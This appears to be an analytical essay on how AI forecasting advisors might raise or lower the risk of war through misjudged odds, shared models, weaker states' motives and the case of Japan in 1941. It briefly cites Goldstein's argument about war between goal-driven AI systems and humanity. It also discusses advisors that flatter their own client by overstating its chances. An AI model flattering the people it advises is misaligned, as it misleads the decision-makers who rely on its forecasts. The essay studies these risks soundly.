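AI systems may also make the balance of power harder to judge, because armed forces are starting to depend on them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a war between AI systems and people would be unusually likely to start from disagreement about who would win. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, developers can't fully explain how their systems will solve a problem, and the systems may behave unexpectedly outside the conditions they were tested in. There is also no record of past wars of this kind.

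Goldstein is writing about a conflict in which AI systems have goals of their own, and some of his reasons apply only to that case, such as that AI systems and people may analyse information differently. But two governments that relied on AI to find targets or direct drones would face the same measurement problems, because each would know its own test results and have to guess at the other's.

Armies misjudged older weapons too. Tchaouchev gives three reasons why armies misjudge new technology before a war has tested it: tests are difficult and depend partly on luck, armies develop different doctrines for the same weapon, and officers promote or belittle new weapons to protect their budgets. In 1940, for example, France treated tanks as support for infantry and expected German armour to move more slowly than it did.

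Cannons became easier to judge after one famous siege, but military AI may not, because developers replace their systems every few months. Governments might learn little about a new version from seeing how well the previous one worked in a war. An AI advisor forecasting a war between two armies that use AI would have very few relevant cases to learn from.

### One model on both sides

Rivals could end up with related advisors without planning to, by buying from the same company or adapting the same freely available model. Their estimates would then agree more often, but whether this would make peace more likely depends on the kind of mistake the model makes.

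Suppose that A and B are evenly matched and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed good by fighting, but both rely on the same model, which puts A's chance of winning at 0.7. A now wants at least 0.6 of the good, and B will let it have up to 0.8. They can still settle, though B gives up more than it needed to. If they had used different models that each overstated their own government's chances, the errors could have led to war.

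Now suppose that the shared model exaggerates the advantage of attacking and gives whichever side attacks first a 0.7 chance of victory. Each government values its own attack at 0.6, so no division of the good satisfies both. The advisors agree completely, and comparing their forecasts would not expose the error, because a real advantage for the attacker would produce the same numbers. Historians have partly blamed exaggerated faith in the offensive for the outbreak of war in 1914, and a widely used model could give many governments the same belief at once.

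A model that leans towards whichever side it is advising would not bring rivals' estimates closer together, even if both used it, as the debates between copies of one model showed.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the spread of common AI systems through military command "algorithmic monoculture". They worry that it removes the variety of thought that armies need to recognise deception and surprise. If rivals used the same model, each could also test a bluff on its own copy to learn which troop movements the other side's AI would flag as a threat and which it would miss. But each government could also use its copy to estimate how a war would go from the rival's position, which would give it a fair idea of what the rival's AI had advised, except where that advice drew on the rival's secrets. No published research has measured how often the AI systems of rival militaries make the same errors,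 so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-tested remedy comes from research on lawsuits, where both sides often expect the judge to favour them. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 49 pairs of business students negotiated over a road accident in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence, so neither had private information. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the plaintiff received the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same evidence, which was $30,560.

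Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award. Half the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Pairs without the exercise (26) | Pairs that listed weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The gap between the guesses is the lawsuit's equivalent of excess optimism, and it arose without private information, patriotism or military pride. In earlier work, members of the same team simply told people about the bias, which had no effect on their guesses or on settlement. The people who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. A warning helped the officials in Friedman's study, but only slightly.

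The stakes were course grades, and 49 pairs is a small sample. Research on lawyers' forecasts found that the same exercise, considering what could go wrong, did not improve their calibration. AI systems may not benefit as much as the students either. When Prasad and Nguyen had debating models consider why their opponents might win, the models' optimism shrank, but most of it remained. A war staff could still require an estimate from the rival's point of view alongside each of its own forecasts, since that would take little effort.

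It would help if even one side studied its own weaknesses. Suppose that A and B each put their chance of winning at 0.7, that the true odds are even, and that war would cost each of them 0.15. Their excess optimism is 0.4, which is more than the combined cost of war, 0.3, so they cannot settle. If A studies its weaknesses and lowers its estimate to 0.55, both sides would accept a division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.45. A gets less than it had hoped for, but more than the 0.35 that war would be worth to it at the true odds.

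Governments could also make an advisor state in advance what would change its forecast. In March it might report a 65% chance of victory, falling to 50% if the rival rejected the next demand and called up its reserves. In June, staff could check the advisor's new forecast against that statement, which would make evidence of the rival's resolve harder to ignore. Nobody appears to have tested this with war forecasts. The closest evidence is a 1980 experiment, cited by Babcock and colleagues, in which people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions.

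Another option is to give one government two competing advisors, built on different models and instructed to disagree, much like the debating systems in the COVID-19 experiment. But if the two advisors were trained on similar data, they might share their worst errors, and a leader could favour whichever gave the better news. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that military academies train officers to routinely challenge AI systems, keep records of command decisions that note possible bias, and stay able to work without them. These proposals are sensible but untested.

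Military exercises can bring rivals' estimates closer together or push them further apart, depending on who sees the results. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Zapad 1999, a Russian exercise that served partly to assess how aggressive Russia's foreign policy should be. If only Russia knew the lessons, the exercise added to its private information. Goldstein suggests using war games to measure what AI systems can do, and the Constantinople evidence implies that these would do more for peace if both sides could watch. Governments will resist showing an enemy their best weapons, for the reasons Meirowitz and Sartori give.

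They might object less to a joint test of the advisors themselves. Two governments could agree on a scenario for a war between two fictional countries, and each could then brief copies of its own system to advise opposite sides, as in the test for flattery. Both would learn whether either system favoured its client, without having to reveal military secrets. However, a government could enter a different system from the one it uses.

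## Would a weaker side still risk a war it is likely to lose?

Two accurate forecasts that agree will keep the peace only if the side they both rank as weaker gives way, and weaker states have often refused. *Asymmetric Conflicts* (Paul 1994) examines six wars that the weaker side started. According to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001), Paul counted twenty such wars between 394 BC and 1993, treating a state as weaker if its rival had at least twice its material power. In the First Balkan War of 1912, for example, Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece attacked Turkey with a smaller combined force and won.

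Weaker sides accept wars far more often than they start them. Arreguín-Toft studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side's population multiplied by its armed forces was at least ten times the other's. The weaker side began only eleven of Paul's twenty wars that fall in this group, which is fewer than one in fifteen of the wars studied. But weaker sides won nearly 30% of all the wars. That share slightly overstates their success, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Many of the wars were also rebellions or colonial conquests, in which the weaker side may not have been offered a peace it could accept.

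Weaker governments also often refuse demands backed by threats of force. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) reports that only 35% of threats meant to change a rival's behaviour have historically succeeded. States typically make such threats against much weaker opponents, according to *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010).

### Four reasons to fight from weakness

A weaker state may hope that its rival will tire of the war. Andrew Mack, whose theory Arreguín-Toft discusses, argued in 1975 that the stronger side usually has less at stake because defeat would not threaten its survival. Its public or elites may therefore force it to stop. A rival with other wars to fight may tire sooner, and *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) finds that dissatisfied weaker states are more likely to challenge the leading power when that power is already at war.

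In Paul's six cases, the most important factor seems to have been a plan for a limited war. The weaker state would seize something quickly and leave its rival to decide whether taking it back was worth more fighting. Arreguín-Toft gives Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 as an example. A government with this plan may know that it would lose a fight to the finish, but it is optimistic that its rival lacks the will for one.

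The other three reasons (fear of worse later, reputation and a leader's own survival) don't require optimism.

A weak state may fight a war it will probably lose if it expects its position to get worse. Suppose that a weak state and a strong one divide a good worth 1 a year for ten years, and that a war this year would decide who gets the good for all ten. Both agree that the weak state has a 30% chance of winning now but only a 5% chance from next year, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 2.9 to the weak state. Peace could give it at most 1.55, made up of the whole good this year and 0.55 over the other nine years, because the strong state would fight next year rather than concede more. The weak state therefore attacks now.

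A weak state may also doubt that concessions would keep it safe. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the "assurance dilemma". Making a threat more believable makes it harder for the target to believe that the threat won't be carried out if it complies. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, gives the example of Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq. NATO-backed rebels deposed and killed him in 2011. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had reason to be wary.

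Debs doubts that mistrust of a rival's future demands causes war by itself. In his model, a weak state that expects its rival to demand more later asks for more now, and the risk of war does not change. This result holds if the stronger side can concede enough in advance, but little that it could offer would compensate a ruler for being overthrown later.

A weaker state may fight to avoid a reputation for giving in, a problem for strong states that Sechser calls Goliath's curse. Suppose a strong state demands something worth 0.1 to a weaker one, which would lose 0.25 on average by fighting. Refusal looks irrational to the strong state. But if the weaker state expects that yielding would lead to two more demands of the same size, it would lose 0.3 in total by yielding, so it fights. Sechser argues that the strong state could avoid this by demanding less or offering something in return, but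 that its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much its target would lose by yielding.

His example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finland to move its frontier back to within 20 miles of the city of Viipuri and destroy its fortifications on the Karelian Isthmus. He fully expected Finland to accept, according to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021). Nikita Khrushchev later recalled that Soviet leaders thought they only had to raise their voices a little. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

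Reputation may not have been Finland's only reason. Beck (2018), in *The Winter War*, writes that the Finns hoped German interest in their country would deter the Soviet Union, although nobody had firmly promised them support. That was optimism about an ally. Debs also objects to the assumption in Sechser's model that the weaker state thinks further confrontations more likely than the stronger one does. He sees no clear reason for this, since a great power with commitments in many places should worry more about its reputation.

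Finally, a leader can benefit from a war that is bad for the country. Suppose a president expects to lose power after making a concession, but to keep it after a victory. Even a 20% chance of winning may then look better than peace. A state's domestic power structure is one of the four factors Paul examined. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* also notes that politicians sometimes take excessive risks to rescue their careers.

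### How both sides can see a path to victory

In Debs's model, both sides can be optimistic even though everyone knows which is stronger. A strong country (A) and a weak one (B) divide a good in each of two rounds. A makes an offer, and B accepts it or fights. If the fight is decisive, the winner takes the good in both rounds. If it ends in stalemate, nobody gets the good in that round, and A makes another offer in the next. A fight is more likely to be decisive when the armies are more unequal. Each country knows its own army's quality and its own willingness to suffer, but can only guess at the other's.

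Debs finds an equilibrium in which A always opens with a harsh offer. Only a B with both a poor army and little resolve accepts it. If B fights and survives the first round, an A with little resolve makes a generous offer, and an A with more resolve makes a harsher one. A therefore hopes that B will collapse in the first round, and B hopes to survive it and then outlast a rival with little resolve.

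Neither side can tell from the other's behaviour how good its army is. A makes the same opening offer whatever its army is like, and B may refuse because its army is good or because it is willing to suffer. If both armies are good, each country can remain optimistic about the first battle even after it sees that the other is ready to fight. Debs uses this to answer Fey and Ramsay's argument that a rival's willingness to fight should destroy optimism.

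The prospect of a second round also makes a strong country more willing to gamble. The numbers below are invented but fit the simplest version of his model, in which only the quality of B's army is secret. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and a share of the good counts equally in both rounds.

| | B's army is poor | B's army is good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fight is decisive | 80% | 50% |
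| B's chance of winning a decisive fight | 10% | 40% |
| Value of war to B in a single round | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Value of war to B over two rounds | 0.14 | 0.425 |

In a single round, offering B 0.03 instead of 0.15 gains A 0.12 if B's army is poor. If the army is good, they fight and A loses 0.6 compared with the larger offer. The smaller offer is better for A only if A thinks the chance of a poor army is above 83%. Over two rounds, the gain rises to 0.285 while the loss stays at 0.6, so A needs to be only 68% sure that the army is poor. The gain rises because a poor army is less likely to force a stalemate and win concessions in the second round.

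If an AI advisor raised A's estimate of the chance that B's army is poor from 65% to 70%, A would choose the harsh offer. War would follow if B's army were actually good.

The weaker side can contribute to mutual optimism even if it expects to lose. Suppose A puts the chance of B's immediate collapse at 70%. B knows that its army is sound, so it puts its chance of surviving the first blow at 70% and the chance that A would then tire at 60%. B therefore gives itself a 42% chance of winning. B cannot both collapse immediately and win, so the two probabilities should total at most 100%, but the two sides' estimates total 112%.

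Debs shows only that such an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, not that it is the usual result of unequal power.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is Debs's main historical case. By 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and the United States had about four times Japan's military capabilities. Japan's leaders knew they were weaker. Before an imperial conference on 6 September 1941, officials wrote that it was "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender. But they did not rule out an end to the war through "a great change in American public opinion", which they thought Japanese victories in the south or a British surrender might cause.

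This forecast was fairly accurate about material strength but wrong about almost everything else that mattered. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, finds that Japan underestimated the cohesion and resolve of an angry American society, and overestimated how far its own martial prowess could make up for American production. He also finds that the Americans underestimated the role of fear and honour in Japanese decisions and overestimated how well economic sanctions would deter war.

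Other scholars give optimism a smaller role in Japan's attack. They argue that its leaders accepted long odds because they feared long-term decline under American economic influence, which is a commitment problem. Debs thinks this explains why peace looked bad to Japan, but not why war seemed to offer a way out. The two explanations are compatible because a government that fears decline will fight with less hope of victory.

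Debs's evidence about the American side is weaker. He quotes President Roosevelt, who spoke in January 1943 of eliminating Japanese war power and in October 1944 of strangling Japanese militarism. Both statements came after Pearl Harbor, so they show what the United States wanted once the war had begun, not that it was optimistic in 1941.

Years of defeats did not end the Japanese hope that the Americans would tire. After the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Declaration in July 1945, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told businessmen that the demand meant the enemy also needed to end the war, and that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do." Battles can reveal which army is stronger, but a leader looking for signs of fatigue may find one even in an ultimatum. In 2023 Ukraine's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, admitted that he had made a similar mistake in expecting Russia's heavy losses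 to stop its war.

### An underdog with good news

An AI advisor could persuade a weaker side that its hopes of winning are realistic. In the two-advisor model, suppose both governments agree that B has a 20% chance of winning, but each advisor then forecasts victory for its own side. If B thinks its own advisor is right 90% of the time and its rival's only 60%, it raises its estimate of its chance of winning to 60%. If the advisors are actually equally accurate, their forecasts cancel out and B's true chance is still 20%.

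Suppose war would cost each side 0.1. Before the forecasts, B would have accepted any share above 0.1. Now it will reject any share below 0.5, including offers that it would once have found generous.

A forecast of victory is also less reliable for an underdog than for a favourite, even when it comes from the same advisor. Suppose B has a 20% chance of being the stronger side, and its advisor is right 70% of the time whichever side is stronger. The advisor will forecast victory for B in 38% of such crises, correctly in 14% and wrongly in 24%. After hearing that forecast, B should therefore put its chance of winning at only 37%, before it considers its rival's forecast. A favourite that starts at 80% should put its chance at 90% after the same forecast. An underdog that confused its advisor's accuracy with its own chance of winning would put that chance at 70%.

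Historical averages could mislead a weaker side too. Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides won 63% of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, such as a conventional attack against guerrilla resistance, but only 24% when the approaches matched. In his theory, however, the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and guerrillas need a sanctuary and a supportive population. An advisor that applied the 63% to a weaker state planning its own invasion would overstate its chances.

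An advisor that relied on older wars might make the opposite error and underrate a weaker side that was defending itself, because the share of wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from about 6% in 1800–1849 to 22% in 1950–1998.

### When one side has a better advisor

The weaker side can go wrong by trusting its own advisor too much or, just as seriously, by assuming that both advisors are equally good.

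Suppose the starting odds are even. A's advisor is right 95% of the time and B's 70%, and each forecasts victory for its own side. A's forecast gives odds of 19 to 1 in A's favour, and B's gives odds of 7 to 3 in B's favour. Combined, the odds are about 8 to 1 in A's favour, so A's chance of winning is 0.89 and B's is 0.11.

If B believes that the advisors are equally accurate, it thinks the two forecasts cancel out and puts its chance of winning at 0.50. A knows how accurate both advisors are and correctly puts its own chance at 0.89. Excess optimism is 0.39, although A has made no mistake and B may know exactly how good its own advisor is. B's only error is to assume that A's advisor is no better.

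If war costs each side 0.1, A wants at least 0.79 of the good and B wants at least 0.40, so no settlement satisfies both. At the true odds, war is worth only 0.01 to B, and A would have let B keep up to 0.21. Forecasts would contradict each other in this way in 16% of crises, and if all of those crises led to war, B would lose 89% of the wars.

Poorer states may be more likely to get the worse advisor, since they have less money for testing, fewer spies and less computing power. But they could buy or copy a good model, and a rich state's advisor may be badly biased. Nobody has published a comparison of the advisors that strong and weak governments use.

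### Resolve, allies and cost

A poor advisor might still compare the two armies quite well, because much of the relevant information is public. In 1965 the United States and its allies had a material advantage over North Vietnam of about 53 to 1 on Arreguín-Toft's measure, even after he halved the stronger side's power to allow for its other commitments. Both sides could see that gap without AI. The United States lost after its public turned against the war, which had lasted much longer than its leaders had led people to expect.

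No study has compared an AI advisor's errors about resolve, allies and cost in forecasts of real wars. In the most relevant test, on the 2026 war with Iran, models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about politics involving several governments. The models in Payne's nuclear games also often misjudged what their rivals would do next. Both results suggest that errors about resolve and allies are a greater danger than errors about cost, but neither study examined which side would give up first.

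Errors about resolve would matter more to the weaker side. Suppose B, the weaker side, has a 70% chance of surviving the first blow and a 20% chance that A would then tire, so its chance of success is 14%. If B's advisor is right about the first blow but puts the chance that A would tire at 60%, B's estimate of success rises to 42%. The same error would distort A's estimate of its own chances much less if A expected to win at once.

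An advisor could also misjudge allies, as Finland did when it counted on Germany. A weaker state might have a 10% chance of winning alone and a 60% chance with a powerful ally. If its advisor puts the probability of help at 50% when it is really 10%, the state's estimated chance of winning rises from 15% to 35%.

An advisor that wrongly assumed a short war would also underestimate its cost. In Arreguín-Toft's data, wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the two sides used the same approach and 4.9 years when they used opposite ones. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* describes both military capabilities and the costs of war as hard to predict and easy to misrepresent, so better systems might not remove these errors.

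### Would a known gap make the weaker side cautious?

If B knew that its advisor was 70% accurate and A's was 95% accurate, and knew both forecasts, it would put its chance of winning at 0.11 and settle. In this model, a known gap in accuracy makes the weaker side cautious even when its own advisor predicts victory.

But B would have to know what A's advisor had forecast. A wants B to think the forecast was favourable, whatever it was, because B would then concede more. If A would stand firm in every case, B learns nothing from A's resolve and must rely on its own advisor alone. B then puts its chance of winning at 0.70, while an A with a favourable forecast still puts its own at 0.89 if it can infer B's forecast. Excess optimism is 0.59, more than when B wrongly thought the advisors were equal. It arises because A's forecast is private and A has a reason to bluff, even though neither side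 has misjudged either advisor.

Governments would also have trouble confirming that one advisor is more accurate than the other, since neither can easily check even its own advisor's accuracy. If A published test results, B might suspect that A had chosen the tests to look impressive, and B's developers would have reasons to deny that their system was worse.

B could become less cautious if it expects the gap to grow. If B thought that A's better AI would soon improve A's army as well as its forecasts, B might prefer to fight now, like the state in the ten-year example. A might also become more aggressive. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that small powers may be worse at making their behaviour unpredictable, so better forecasting could make it easier for a great power to attack them.

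A state that knows it is weaker may still go to war. Japan's leaders understood the difference in material strength and went to war anyway. A government told that its rival has a better advisor could likewise accept that the rival's forecasts are better and still go to war, betting that the rival lacks the will to act on them.

### Can advice change the other reasons?

A state may still go to war after an honest forecast of defeat because it fears decline, wants to protect its reputation or has a leader who fears losing power. AI advice could affect these motives too, because each depends on expectations about something other than who would win.

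In the ten-year example, the weak state attacked because its chance of winning would fall from 30% to 5%. If the chance would really fall only to 25%, the two sides could find a peaceful deal that was better for both. An advisor that wrongly forecast a fall to 5% could cause a war by being too pessimistic about the future, without being too optimistic about the present. A more accurate forecast would prevent that war, but accuracy would not prevent a war if the steep decline were real.

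Advisors could do more about Goliath's curse, because it arises partly from the stronger side not knowing what the weaker side stands to lose by conceding. A great power could have a copy of its advisor play the weaker government and ask it how a concession would hurt that government at home and in later disputes. If the copy judged that the total harm would be three times the direct loss from meeting the demand, the great power could ask for less or offer something in return. Nobody has tested whether AI systems estimate such harm well. The weaker side's advisor could also make the problem worse by exaggerating how many demands would follow the first.

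A leader fighting for political survival is the hardest to influence. Ministers and voters may not share the leader's reasons for gambling, and might oppose the war if they saw a forecast of defeat. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that widely available forecasts could help citizens hold leaders to account, but that politicians could also use such systems to manipulate public opinion. Leaders with the most to lose from publishing a forecast of defeat would have the strongest reason to keep it secret or ask another advisor.
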